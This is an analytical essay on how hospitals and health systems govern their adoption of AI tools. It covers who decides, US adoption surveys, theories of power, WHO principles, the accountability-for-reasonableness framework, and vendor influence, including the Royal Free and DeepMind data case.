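# Ethical governance and power in the adoption of AI by health organisations

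## Health organisations, their AI tools, and the sources of power inside them

Health organisations provide care through hospitals, hospital groups, clinic networks and, in England, NHS trusts, which run hospitals for the National Health Service. They now use artificial intelligence for tasks ranging from predicting which patients will deteriorate to writing up consultations. Each organisation has to decide which tools to buy, who must use them, who checks that they work and who can switch them off. Governance is the set of rules, roles and procedures for making these decisions. Ethical governance also requires the organisation to be able to justify its choices to the patients and staff they affect. Power matters here because the people who choose a tool are often not the people who work with it, and patients, whose care depends on it, usually have no part in the choice.

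### Who decides in a hospital

A board sits at the top of most hospitals. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations, in *§ 482.12 Condition of participation* (2015), makes this board, which it calls the "governing body", legally responsible for the conduct of a hospital that takes part in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Under the same section, the board appoints doctors after considering what the existing doctors recommend, approves their bylaws and holds them to account for the quality of care. The doctors also have a body of their own, the organised medical staff, which the 2020 edition of the Code makes responsible for the quality of medical care. So a US hospital has two lines of authority under the board, one running through the executives to the departments and the other through the medical profession.

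Executives run the hospital from day to day and normally sign the contracts. The important ones for AI are the chief executive, the chief medical officer and the chief information officer, who heads the IT department. Below them, managers and department heads set budgets, rotas and targets. Doctors diagnose, prescribe and sign the record. Nurses watch patients around the clock, so they receive many alerts. As IT staff connect a new tool to the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which the hospital keeps patient records, they often make small decisions with large effects, such as whose screen shows a warning. Vendors, the companies that sell or license the tools, have no rank in the hospital, but they design the product and write the first draft of the contract. Hospitals ask patients to consent to treatment but do not usually ask them to approve the software used in it.

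Formal responsibility for a tool that changes care is hard to assign to one person. The 2020 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations makes the board, the medical staff and the administrators jointly accountable for the hospital's programme of quality improvement and patient safety, which would seem to cover a sepsis alert or an automated note. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025) that 74% of US hospitals with predictive AI (models that give a risk score or a classification) named more than one party as accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Sharing this responsibility may help hospitals catch more errors, but it may also lead each party to assume that another has checked.

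Arrangements in England can be looser still. When asked whether it had an AI ethics committee, East Lancashire Hospitals NHS Trust replied that it had an AI steering group "under which ethical use would be considered" (*What AI systems the trust is using/piloting, what for and from when?*). The trust had no separate AI strategy at the time, though it was already using software that listens to consultations and planned to extend it across the trust.

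### The kinds of tool

The standard example of predictive AI is the sepsis alert. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delaying treatment increases the risk of death. The software uses vital signs and laboratory results from the EHR to calculate a risk score, and warns a nurse or doctor when the score crosses a threshold. Somebody has to set that threshold. Lowering it catches more cases but also produces more false alarms, which take up nurses' time.

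Imaging tools are also predictive, but they work on pictures. One kind marks CT scans of the head that appear to show bleeding inside the skull, so that a radiologist, the doctor who interprets scans, can read those first. An ambient scribe uses generative AI, which produces text or other content. It records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. An agent carries out a task by itself, such as booking an appointment.

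These tools differ in where a person can step in. A nurse can ignore a sepsis alert, and a doctor can rewrite a scribe's draft before signing it. With a scheduling agent, the first person to notice a mistake may be the patient who turns up on the wrong day. Agents are so new that the American Hospital Association (2026), the trade body for US hospitals, added them to its yearly technology questionnaire only this year.

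### How many hospitals use them

That questionnaire is the main source of national figures for the United States. The association sends it to the chief executive of every US hospital, including non-members, and asks that the person who knows most about health IT, typically the chief information officer, fill it in. The last question in the American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) is whether that officer has reviewed the answers if someone else completed the form. One respondent from the technical side therefore answers for the whole hospital, and the results show what the IT department believes is in use. In 2024, 21% of hospitals with predictive AI answered "don't know" when asked about testing it for bias, so even the best-informed person may have incomplete knowledge of the hospital's AI.

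The response rate among non-federal acute care hospitals was 58% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. To correct for non-response, the analysts estimate each hospital's probability of answering from its size, ownership, region and a few other traits, then weight each reply by the inverse of that probability. A reply from a hospital with a 25% chance of answering therefore counts four times. This method cannot correct for differences that those traits do not capture. If hospitals that are keen on AI are also more likely to answer a survey about it, the national figures are too high.

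In 2024, 71% of hospitals reported predictive AI built into their EHR, up from 66% in 2023, according to Chang and colleagues. This broad definition includes traditional statistical models as well as machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data. The questionnaire gives APACHE IV, a formula for scoring how ill intensive care patients are, as an example. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) show that only 52% of hospitals had machine learning built into their EHR in 2024. They also found that 31.5% had generative AI built in and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

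In the newest survey, from 2025, 81% of the 2,203 hospitals with usable answers used some form of AI, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. The most common uses were ambient scribes, at 73% of hospitals, and predicting risks for inpatients, at 70%. Richwine and colleagues describe the growth of generative AI as far beyond what hospitals had projected a year before. Part of that gap comes from a change of measure, since the 77% includes tools that run outside the EHR and the 2024 figure does not. Inside the EHR, the share was 61%, nearly double the 31.5% of 2024 but only about five points above what hospitals had said they planned. The 69% for predictive AI does not mean a decline from 71% in 2024, because the 2024 calculation left out hospitals that answered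 "don't know", while the 2025 one counts them as not using AI.

A "yes" on the form also gives little information about the extent of use, since it could mean a pilot in one clinic or a tool on every ward. The 2026 questionnaire begins to separate the two with questions about whether a few named tools, including sepsis alerts and head-bleed flags, are in routine use.

The widest gap in the 2024 figures is between hospitals in a multi-hospital system, 86% of which used predictive AI, and independent hospitals, 37% of which did. Money and size explain some of this gap, but in 2025 system members were still 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI after Richwine and colleagues adjusted for size, ownership, operating margin and EHR vendor. For generative AI the adjusted gap was 16 points. The 2024 data on generative AI are less clear. Everson and colleagues found that system membership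 made almost no difference to whether a hospital used generative AI or planned to within a year, once they had adjusted for other factors. Those factors included experience with predictive AI, however, which systems may pass on to their members. Chang and colleagues attribute some of the large changes in their figures to decisions made at system level. Staff at a member hospital may therefore be using tools chosen by people elsewhere in the system.

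Figures from other countries are less complete, but they do not suggest that the United States is unusual. In Britain, 75% of radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier, and 58% used it to find features of interest in scans, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. The comparable US figure is the 55% of hospitals that use AI to help interpret images. The British figure is more reliable because every department's clinical director answered, though it counts departments, not hospitals. In France, the health minister's foreword to the Health Data Hub's *Stratégie intelligence artificielle et données de santé 2025-2028* (2025) gives a figure of more than six establishments in ten, citing the national hospital federation.

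### Two accounts of power

Social power, which here means the capacity to influence what others do, can help explain why a doctor starts using a tool she did not ask for. The best-known list of its bases comes from the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, who distinguished five in 1959; Raven later added a sixth, informational power. A person can have power without exercising it, so a manager who could discipline a doctor has coercive power even if the manager never considers doing so.

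Sun (2021), in *Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Public Healthcare*, applied the six bases to three Chinese hospitals that had bought AI from the same vendor, iFlytek. The study used 29 interviews with 24 people and on-site observation, and it gives examples of each base.

| Base of power | Why people go along | Example from Sun's hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive | They expect a penalty if they refuse | One hospital kept nurses out of its lobby on Saturdays, so that patients met a reception robot instead |
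| Reward | They expect a benefit | The vendor gave prizes to doctors for frequent use and helpful feedback |
| Legitimate | They accept that the other person's position carries a right to direct them | Doctors had to report on their use of AI at a weekly meeting |
| Expert | They trust the other person's superior knowledge | A vendor employee sat with a doctor during working hours and solved problems as they arose |
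| Referent | They identify with a person or group | A patient saw someone else using the robot and wanted to try it |
| Informational | The information itself persuades them | A manager read vendor staff's social media posts and came to think well of the product |

The boundaries between these types of power are less firm than they look in the table. The case of the patients in the lobby fits Sun's own definition of coercion (the threat of a penalty) rather badly, because the hospital took away their alternative but nobody threatened them. Sun also classifies the vendor's training sessions as informational power in one passage and as expert power in another. The distinction between these two still matters, because expert power lasts only as long as the doctor trusts the expert, whereas a doctor convinced by the evidence no longer needs the expert.

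The list works best when one person is trying to get another to do something. It is much weaker on changes that nobody intended, for which the work of the French philosopher Michel Foucault is more useful. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975) and later writings, Foucault argued that power exists in relationships, in the ways some people's actions shape what others can do, and is not something a person possesses. He also tied power to knowledge, because what counts as knowledge in a place helps to decide whose judgement prevails. On this view, power shifts whenever what counts as knowledge changes.

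If a ward installs a sepsis alert, the nurses' influence may change. Before the alert, the nurse at the bedside was often the first to sense that something was wrong, and the doctor came because the nurse called. The nurse had little formal authority but a good deal of influence from being close to the patient. Now that a score also appears on the doctor's screen, the doctor may start to ask for it before coming, in which case the nurse's impression counts for less. Equally, the nurse could use a high score to insist that the doctor come. In neither case has anyone issued an order, offered a reward or claimed a right, so someone looking for the six bases of power would find hardly any sign of them. Researchers would need to observe the ward to learn which way the influence moves.

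The relational view also has weaknesses. The philosopher Nancy Fraser objected in 1981 that Foucault describes how power works without giving a standard for telling acceptable power from unacceptable. If influence runs through every relationship in the hospital, it is also hard to say who should answer for the result. Under the six bases, it is at least possible to identify the person who offered the reward or made the threat.

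### Professional jurisdiction

Doctors also have a source of power as a group, which sociologists call professional jurisdiction. It covers the tasks that a profession controls and can keep others from doing. Eliot Freidson's *Profession of Medicine* (1970) attributed the special position of doctors to their autonomy, meaning that they had won the right to control their own work and to be the only judges of whether they did it well. Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) shifted attention from single professions to the competition between them. Abbott argued that a profession holds a task by claiming that the task requires its abstract knowledge, and that it must establish this claim in law, in public opinion and in the workplace. A claim may hold in law but not in the workplace, as when a decision is legally reserved to doctors but experienced nurses make it every night. New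 technology unsettles such arrangements because it can make a task easier to hand over, or create a new one that no profession yet controls. The head-bleed flag does a little of both. Radiologists still interpret the scan and sign the report, so their legal claim is intact, but software now influences which scan they read first, and somebody has to decide how far to trust its ordering. A radiologist could claim that decision as a medical judgement, and the IT department could claim it as a software setting.

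## Ethical standards for deciding about AI

Whether radiologists or the IT department control the order of head scans, they need a standard for doing it well. Ethical oversight should supply one, and it has to cover more than accuracy. A hospital can buy software that performs exactly as the vendor promised and still wrong people with it, for instance by recording patients who never agreed, or by holding a nurse responsible for an alert she could not check.

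Sriharan, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, want equity, transparency and responsibility to guide every stage of developing and using AI. One of their cases is a model that DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, built with the US Department of Veterans Affairs in 2019 to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. It was trained on the records of more than 700,000 veterans, only about 6% of them women. On a scale where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect, the model scored about 84% for men and 71% for women when predicting severe injury. A single average would have hidden this gap because nearly all the patients were men.

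In another of their cases, which involved no faulty prediction, two NHS trusts exchanged patient data for shares in Sensyne Health, an AI company. The trusts lost nearly £15 million between them in 2022, when the company left the London Stock Exchange and its shares collapsed. Even if the shares had risen, patients could reasonably have asked who decided to trade their data, and on what grounds.

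### The World Health Organization's principles

The most widely cited standards come from the World Health Organization (WHO). When WHO launched its guidance in June 2021, its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, warned that AI could be misused and cause harm, according to UN News' *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021). The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, republished the text as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). WHO bases its six principles for AI on four requirements that it considers uncontroversial: avoid harming people, promote their well-being, treat them fairly, and respect their interest in making decisions about their own lives.

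| Principle | What it asks of a health organisation |
|---|---|
| Protect autonomy | Keep people in control of medical decisions and obtain patients' informed consent |
| Promote well-being, safety and the public interest | Measure the tool's performance for as long as staff use it |
| Ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility | Publish how it decided to adopt the tool, how it will evaluate it and what limits it knows of |
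| Foster responsibility and accountability | Give people whom the tool has harmed a way to question decisions and obtain redress |
| Ensure inclusiveness and equity | Look for bias, and reduce differences in power between patients and providers and between vendors and users |
| Promote AI that is responsive and sustainable | Put failures right, if necessary by ending use, and prepare staff for changes in their work |

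WHO also has a proposal for cases in which several parties share responsibility, as they do in most US hospitals with predictive AI. To avoid cases where "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility", it suggests holding everyone involved in developing and deploying a tool responsible, whatever they intended and however little control they had. This would give each party a reason to check the tool, but it might seem unfair to a nurse who had no say in buying it.

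In January 2024 WHO added guidance on large multi-modal models, which are generative models that can take in text, images and other data. The guidance makes 40 recommendations to governments, companies and care providers, according to *Tackling Bias, Inequality, Lack of Privacy* (Stawiska, 2024). WHO calls a hospital that uses such a model a "deployer". It expects deployers to keep a model out of settings where they know that its biases or errors make it unsuitable, and to warn users of the risks more prominently than in fine print. In some circumstances they should suspend the model even if no law requires it. These duties continue after approval because a model's answers can change over time and staff can use it in ways nobody foresaw.

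### When the principles conflict

The principles on the list leave much undecided about how to use an ambient scribe. Autonomy suggests asking every patient for permission at every visit and accepting a refusal without fuss. Well-being may favour recording nearly everyone, if doctors listen better when they are not typing. Equity alone can support opposite choices. If the scribe makes more mistakes when a patient speaks through an interpreter, leaving these patients out denies them whatever benefit it brings, but including them gives them worse notes.

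WHO concedes that such cases "require weighing up and balancing" and mentions a possible trade-off between a model's accuracy and how well it can be explained, but it does not rank or weight the principles. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that principles work in medicine because doctors share an aim, have long-established professional norms and tested ways of putting principles into practice, and face legal and professional sanctions. AI developers, in Mittelstadt's view, have much less of this. A hospital is better placed to apply principles than a software company because its doctors and nurses belong to such professions, but most of the people who make the products it reviews do not.

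In *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang and Xu (2026) argue that ethics frameworks often treat fairness or transparency as properties to secure before a tool goes live, whereas many risks appear later, as staff and patients come to rely on it. They add that users may care less about a model's inner workings than about who takes responsibility for its output and where to go if it is wrong. They acknowledge that their argument is conceptual and has not been tested empirically. Their criticism also doesn't fit WHO's guidance well, because that guidance asks for monitoring throughout use and accepts that a hospital may have to stop using a tool.

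The principles are still useful. They rule out some options, such as recording patients in secret, and help a committee remember considerations it might otherwise forget. When several acceptable options remain, WHO asks for "a decision-making process that stakeholders will consider fair and legitimate", but its six principles do not specify that process.

### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin had already developed such a process for managed care, the American arrangement in which an insurer controls which treatments it will pay for. They observed that reasonable people disagree about how to weigh one patient's needs against another's, and that no agreed principle settles the matter, yet somebody has to decide. They argued that those who lose can accept the decision as legitimate if the process meets four conditions, which they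 called relevance, publicity, appeal and revision, and enforcement. Their approach is known as accountability for reasonableness.

Researchers have since applied the four conditions inside hospitals. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* is a case study of a hospital in Uganda. The nearest precedent for AI is *Adoption of an innovation to repair aortic aneurysms at a Canadian hospital*, which uses the conditions to judge how a hospital adopted a new way to repair dangerous bulges in the body's main artery.

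A hypothetical case illustrates what the conditions would require of an AI decision. A hospital has tried an ambient scribe with thirty volunteer doctors in three clinics, and most of the doctors liked it. The chief information officer now proposes it for all outpatient clinics, and the vendor offers a discount if the hospital signs by the end of the month.

Relevance means that the hospital's reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on the decision. In this framework, fair-minded people are those who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. Time saved, errors in notes, privacy and price, including the discount, all qualify, but the vendor's deadline is no reason to skip testing in clinics that the trial left out. The hope that fuller notes will let the hospital bill more for the same visit is harder to judge. The finance director may find this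 obviously relevant, while patients who pay part of the bill may not. The condition requires the finance director to state and defend the reason, but it does not resolve the disagreement.

The publicity condition requires the hospital to make public both its decision and the reasons for it. A waiting-room sign about the doctors' use of AI would disclose only the decision. The hospital would also have to publish its trial results, including the scribe's mistakes, and state that the doctors were volunteers, who probably liked the idea to begin with. The hospital cannot meet the condition if the vendor's contract forbids it to publish error rates, so it needs to settle this before signing.

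Appeal and revision cover both individual disputes and the policy as a whole. A patient who finds a wrong diagnosis in the note needs someone who can correct it. Yang and Xu list several routes, including a complaints channel, the correction or withdrawal of faulty text, and a human reviewer, and they want the hospital to assign each to a named team or committee. If a psychiatrist notices that patients talk less freely when software is recording them, that is a reason to reopen the decision for the whole clinic. Such an appeal is much harder to win if managers have meanwhile shortened appointments on the assumption that the scribe saves time, because reversing the decision would then lengthen waiting lists. A hospital that takes this condition seriously would not shorten appointments until it had reviewed the scribe.

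Enforcement means that someone makes sure the hospital keeps to the other three conditions, either through its own rules or through public regulation. The board could, for example, refuse to release money for further clinics until the trial results were public and a reviewer from outside the IT department had read the complaints. If the chief information officer both proposed the scribe and ran the appeals, the condition would fail, however good the officer's intentions. (Later sections describe how real committees work, who consults staff and patients, and what the law requires.)

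Hospitals seem to find this last condition the hardest to meet. In *What do hospital decision-makers in Ontario, Canada, have to say*, a survey that predates AI scribes, chief executives assessed the fairness of priority setting in their own hospitals. Their answers showed ample room for improvement, most of all on enforcement. Chief executives have reason to rate their own hospitals generously, so the true picture may have been worse.

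Daniels and Sabin designed their framework for rationing, where the main danger is an unfair refusal. With AI, a hospital may approve something harmful, and a fair procedure will not stop it from adopting a badly tested scribe if everyone involved has misread the evidence. The procedure therefore cannot replace safety testing or the limits set by WHO's principles. Within those limits, it answers the objection about conflict by giving the hospital a defensible way to choose when the principles do not settle the matter.

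Supporters of the framework also concede, in *The Need for Global Application of the Accountability for Reasonableness Approach*, that it is still not universally used after more than two decades of discussion. They report concerns from people who prefer quantitative, reproducible evidence to broad participation. In the scribe's case, these critics would trust the measured error rate over the psychiatrist's impression. Whoever decides which kind of evidence counts has power over the decision, because that choice shapes it before anyone starts to exchange reasons.

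### How AI may move authority

Power can also shift after the decision, through changes in daily work that nobody voted on. *Striking the balance* (Hähnel, Pfeiffer and Graßmann, 2024) examines this in German healthcare organisations, using Foucault's view of power. It draws on more than 30 interviews with medical staff and a week of fieldwork on two hospital wards.

Hähnel and colleagues begin their argument with the fact that AI needs data in a standard form. The more closely a ward's routines fit that form, the easier it is to introduce the software, so the hospital has a reason to adapt the ward to the tool. Whoever defines the standard categories gains influence over how everyone else works. A nurse's sense that a patient is getting worse carries less weight because it is hard to enter in a field on a screen. If the software then takes over part of the task, staff have fewer chances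 to gain that kind of experience, and they depend on the tool more. Hähnel and colleagues regard the manufacturers of AI systems as an important new authority in health care. They do not expect patients to gain power over medical staff in the short or medium term.

The claim that AI moves authority by standardising work is a plausible hypothesis, but the interviews give some support only to its starting point. Doctors and nurses described documenting more, and in greater detail, as their work became digital, and one nurse spoke of always having to keep in mind what the doctor wanted. These remarks fit the account of standardisation and hierarchy, but they concern digital records and medical rank in general. Hähnel and colleagues do not compare a ward before and after an AI tool arrived, and they accept that only empirical studies can definitively settle what effects AI will have.

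Hähnel and colleagues illustrate the ethical problem with an invented hospital that introduces an AI system for recommending medicines. Prescribing errors fall and the hospital's finances recover. Doctors rely on the recommendations more and more, though they still check each one. Nurses correct some of them because they know how particular patients react to a drug, and they worry about their jobs. The technical administration grows, and patients are no more satisfied than before. Hähnel and colleagues infer that the technical administrators could gain power and responsibility, while doctors and nurses would take on more supervision and find their work less attractive. Managers who tracked only errors and costs would call the project a success. The invented case shows that these effects could conceivably occur together, and it is a useful warning about what to measure, but it is not evidence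 of how often they do. It is also not obvious that doctors who check every recommendation have lost much power.

Hähnel and colleagues then set out three ways for the hospital to respond. Restitution would restore a fair distribution of power, if necessary by withdrawing the system. Exploitation would use the shift to reorganise the hospital without regard for justice. Compensation, which they prefer, would leave the shift in place but make whoever gains power the first to answer when something goes wrong. In the medicines example, the technical administrators would have to answer for a bad recommendation before the doctor did. The same rule would be useful for the invented scribe, where the people who design the note template should answer for what it leaves out.

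They dismiss exploitation because it ignores fairness, which is reasonable. Their case against restitution is weaker. They first say that restitution applies if power was distributed fairly, or at least more fairly, before the AI arrived, but later reject it largely because hardly any institution was just to begin with. A hospital can conclude that a tool has made matters worse even if its past was not perfectly fair. Their further point, that fairness before and after is very hard to measure, is stronger, although compensation also depends on working out who has gained and who has lost.

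Compensation also has a gap, because making the administrators liable burdens the winners without necessarily helping the losers. Hähnel and colleagues say that compensation must make up for disadvantages and rebalance power, and they give the example of a robot that takes over an unpleasant job. A nurse might welcome the robot, but it would not make a doctor listen to her. They admit that compensation is difficult to carry out and that, if it fails, it turns into one of the other two responses.

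### Does fair procedure need virtue?

Hähnel and colleagues think that ethical decisions about AI need virtues as well as rules. By virtues they mean settled dispositions to act well, such as honesty, justice and humility. Adapting a line of Kant's, they write that "procedural justice without virtues is empty, and virtues without procedural justice are blind". They take the business ethicist Muel Kaptein's model of ethical company culture, add virtues from writers on medicine and technology, and match the virtues to the different groups in a hospital.

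This is partly right, because all four conditions depend on somebody acting in good faith. The finance director in the scribe example could publish a respectable reason and keep the real one private, and no rule about publicity would reveal it. The appeal procedure likewise relies on a junior nurse being willing to risk annoying the manager who bought the tool.

There is little support for the much larger claim that virtue training would correct shifts in power. Hähnel and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Andrew McNamara and colleagues, who showed software developers and students a professional code of ethics and found that it did not change how they answered ethical dilemmas. This is evidence that reading a code does little for programmers, but it does not show that lessons in character would do more for hospital staff. Hähnel and colleagues did not test their own list, which they describe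 as incomplete and not yet concrete enough.

Relying on courage could also ask the most of those with the least power, because a nurse risks more by objecting than a chief executive does. Yang and Xu argue that responsibility cannot rest on individual vigilance where staff are short of time and differ widely in expertise, so the institution has to build it into its structure. Hähnel and colleagues partly agree, since they want organisations to create conditions in which staff can develop good character. A hospital can go further and reduce the courage its procedures require, for example by letting a nurse send her objection to someone outside her manager's control who has to reply in writing.

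## How vendors influence what hospitals adopt

Vendors often shape a hospital's choice of tools before staff have a proposal to object to. They decide which tools come with software the hospital already owns, how much evidence to provide and what goes into the first draft of the contract. They may also offer a tool free or as a joint research project. Even when a vendor does this honestly and the hospital is glad of the result, it narrows the options that executives and committees consider.

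### Tools that come with the record system

Hospitals rarely change their EHR because doing so is slow and expensive. According to *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston put the cost of moving to Epic, the biggest EHR vendor in the United States, at $405 million in higher expenses and lost patient revenue. Once the system is in place, its vendor can add a predictive tool that reads the existing records, shows a score on a screen nurses already use and falls under the existing contract. Another company with an equally accurate tool has to connect it to the EHR, pass a security review and negotiate its own terms, all of which also takes work from the hospital's staff. Sometimes a risk score comes with an upgrade, so the hospital only has to decide whether to switch it off, and a busy IT department may never ask anyone to make that decision.

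EHR vendors are also the most common source of predictive AI. Chang and colleagues found that among US hospitals that used it in 2024, 80% had models from their EHR vendor, 52% had models from another company and 50% had built some themselves. Many hospitals had more than one source. The share with models from their EHR vendor had barely changed since 2023, while the share with models from another company had fallen from 59% and the share with models they had built themselves from 54%. The questionnaire is somewhat biased towards EHR vendors because it covers only models that display their results in the EHR or in an app opened from it. It would not count, for example, an alert for bleeding in the head that appears only in radiologists' imaging software.

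In 2024, 90% of hospitals using the market leader's EHR used predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals with other vendors. Chang and colleagues do not name the leader, but it is almost certainly Epic. The 40-point gap probably overstates the leader's influence, because large hospitals and members of multi-hospital systems tend to choose the leader and would probably use more AI whatever EHR they had. Among hospitals with 400 beds or more, 96% used predictive AI, compared with 59% of those with fewer than 100.

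A rough calculation shows how much of the gap this sorting could explain. If the EHR vendor made no difference, 86% of system members and 37% of independent hospitals would use predictive AI whichever vendor they had. The sorting would be strongest if all 1,197 of the leader's customers in the survey belonged to systems, which is surely an overestimate. The other vendors would then serve the remaining 423 system members and all 460 independents, and about 60% of their customers would use AI, compared with 86% of the leader's. System membership could therefore explain at most about 26 points of the 40-point gap. The rest may come from differences in hospitals' size, money and location, or from the leader's products. Following hospitals that change vendor and comparing their use of AI before and after would give better evidence.

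For predictive AI, bundling by the leading EHR vendor seems to have added to what hospitals use more than it shut out competitors. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 51% of the leader's customers had third-party models, almost the same as the 54% of other vendors' customers. The larger difference was in models from the hospital's own EHR vendor, which 90% of the leader's customers had, against 59% of the others. Most of the fall in third-party models since 2023 also came from customers of other vendors, among whom the share with such models dropped from 69% to 54%. The survey does not show which tool staff rely on when two disagree.

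### What a buyer can inspect

Before signing a contract, a hospital can watch a demonstration, read the vendor's studies and ask other customers, but it usually cannot examine the training data or see complaints from hospitals that stopped using the tool. Vendors say this secrecy protects their trade secrets. That is a reasonable argument for withholding a model's design, but a much weaker one for withholding its error rates, because a competitor cannot use them to copy the product.

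*From Asking “What” to “Says Who”* (2025), an essay on power in medical AI, argues that some companies use confidentiality agreements and limits on independent testing to control what outsiders can find out. Its evidence includes an interview with a clinician-researcher who said that a "right of first refusal" in a partnership contract prevented academics from publishing their results. That phrase normally means a first option to buy or license something, so the clause may not have given the company a veto over publication. One interview also cannot show how common such clauses are. There is still a conflict of interest, since a researcher has a duty to report that a tool disappoints and the company's investors would prefer that the finding stay private.

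An EHR vendor also has information about the market that others can't easily get. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), a useful study by researchers at Emory University, used information on which Epic customers had installed ambient scribes, obtained with Epic's permission. Epic could have blocked the most direct way of doing the study by refusing.

A hospital can avoid much of this by testing the tool on its own patients (local validation). Researchers have done this with Epic's sepsis model, and the next section describes the results. Among hospitals with predictive AI in 2024, 80% of the market leader's customers had checked most or all of their models for accuracy on local data, compared with 52% of other vendors' customers. Dependence on a powerful vendor therefore doesn't seem to make hospitals careless, although the leader's customers may simply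 have more analysts. Independent hospitals are in the weakest position, because 82% got models from their EHR vendor but only 41% had checked most or all of their models, compared with 76% of hospitals in health systems.

### Contracts over data, updates and exit

The contract governs what happens after the vendor's demonstration. The clauses that matter most for power cover the use of patients' data, changes to the software and what the hospital gets back when the contract ends. Indemnity, the promise to pay for harm, also matters but belongs under liability.

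The best-known example of a weak data agreement is the contract that the Royal Free, an NHS trust in London, signed with Google UK Limited on 30 September 2015. It let DeepMind process patient records to test Streams, a phone app that warned doctors and nurses of acute kidney injury. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, DeepMind began on 18 November with partial but identifiable records of about 1.6 million people, including patients who had come to the hospital in the previous five years. Streams reviewed test results automatically but was not yet AI in any strong sense, and DeepMind described AI alerts as a future development. The app was separate from the model that DeepMind later trained on American veterans' records.

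Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spent a year investigating the Royal Free trust's use of patient records to test an app with DeepMind. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) reported that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act, partly because it had not adequately told patients what it was doing. The trust argued that the testing counted as direct care, for which a hospital may treat a patient's consent as implied. The ICO rejected this because someone who had visited the emergency department would not have expected a company to use their records to test an app. It also found that the trust had not shown why DeepMind needed so many records, that the agreement did too little to limit the data to what was needed, and that nobody had assessed the privacy risks before the project started.

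The ICO could fine an organisation up to £500,000. It instead asked the trust to sign an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would keep patients' confidence in future trials, complete a privacy assessment and commission an audit. Patients who had never heard of Streams received no remedy beyond these changes.

The vendor's share of responsibility is debatable. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, the DeepMind executives Suleyman and King (2017) admitted that the 2015 agreement could have been much more detailed and that they had underestimated the rules on patient data. They also stressed that the trust had stayed in control of the data and that DeepMind had acted on its instructions. The law firm A&O Shearman called DeepMind's involvement "in many ways, a red herring", because most of the ICO's criticisms would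 have applied equally if the trust had built the app itself. This is a fair account of legal duty, because the trust had to justify the use of the records, but it is less convincing about influence. A trust that builds its own app has no agreement with an outside company that could be flawed, and Suleyman and King linked DeepMind's mistakes to its rush to work with doctors and nurses.

The trust and DeepMind replaced the contract while the investigation was under way. A letter from the trust's medical director (Powis, 2016) lists three documents dated 10 November 2016: a services agreement, a separate agreement on processing information, and a letter ending the old arrangement with Google UK. The privacy assessment that went with them is dated 17 November, almost exactly a year after DeepMind started work on the records. DeepMind published the new contract and signed similar ones with other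 trusts.

By July 2019 the trust had done what the regulator asked, according to the ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019). It had also shown that the clinical tests needed large volumes of data to keep patients safe. Part of the original fault was therefore that the trust had not justified in advance something it could later defend. By then Streams was moving from DeepMind to a new unit, Google Health. The ICO warned the trusts that used Streams to get their legal documents in order and to use checks such as audits and reports rather than rely on the contract alone. These trusts had chosen DeepMind and now had a different partner. In 2021 Google announced that it would withdraw Streams.

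Changes at a vendor are a particular risk when the company is small. Alami, Lehoux and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the integration of artificial intelligence in healthcare organisations and systems*, interviewed 29 managers, clinicians, patients, vendors and others in 2021 at a large teaching hospital in Quebec, which had 87 AI projects. Many of the vendors were start-ups whose investors hoped to sell their shares at a profit. Such a company might go bankrupt, sell itself to a multinational or stop updating its product, and the hospital could not always maintain or replace the product itself. One interviewee said the hospital sometimes had no guarantee of getting its data back from a vendor or the vendor's cloud provider.

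Two managers in Quebec described paying an unbudgeted CA$20,000 to CA$30,000 a year for cloud storage. The sum is small for an organisation with 14,000 staff, but the managers thought that such costs could end a clinically useful project if neither the hospital nor the health ministry would cover them. A contract that fixes the price of storage, requires notice before an update and obliges the vendor to return data in a usable form would deal with much of this, but it would not keep the product running if the vendor went bankrupt.

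### Free tools and joint research

The Quebec hospital could not pay the full cost of the AI it wanted, so it let companies develop and test products there in return for free licences, some for a fixed period and some for life. The companies got clinicians' time, expert knowledge of the data, and a famous hospital to show to other customers. One vendor described the hospital as a gateway to the health systems of Quebec and other provinces. The vendor in Sun's Chinese hospitals had given prizes to individual doctors, but in Quebec the reward went to the hospital, and much of the work fell to staff who were not paid for it.

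Interviewees also feared that these partnerships would lead the hospital to take up the products that companies wanted to develop and lose the freedom to look for ones that met its own needs. About 82 of the 87 projects were still in development or early introduction, and only four had become part of regular services. This suggests that a free pilot can take up clinicians' time for years without becoming a service. It does not prove that free licences lead to poor choices, because AI projects were young everywhere in 2021.

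Vendors instead blamed the slow progress on influential clinician-researchers who were developing competing products inside the hospital. One vendor called this a conflict of interest and unfair competition. The complaint deserves an answer, because doctors who want their own tools adopted are poor judges of competing ones. One manager said that companies labelled ordinary rule-based software as AI to win contracts, and another said that the hospital was partly to blame because it had pressed vendors to include AI.

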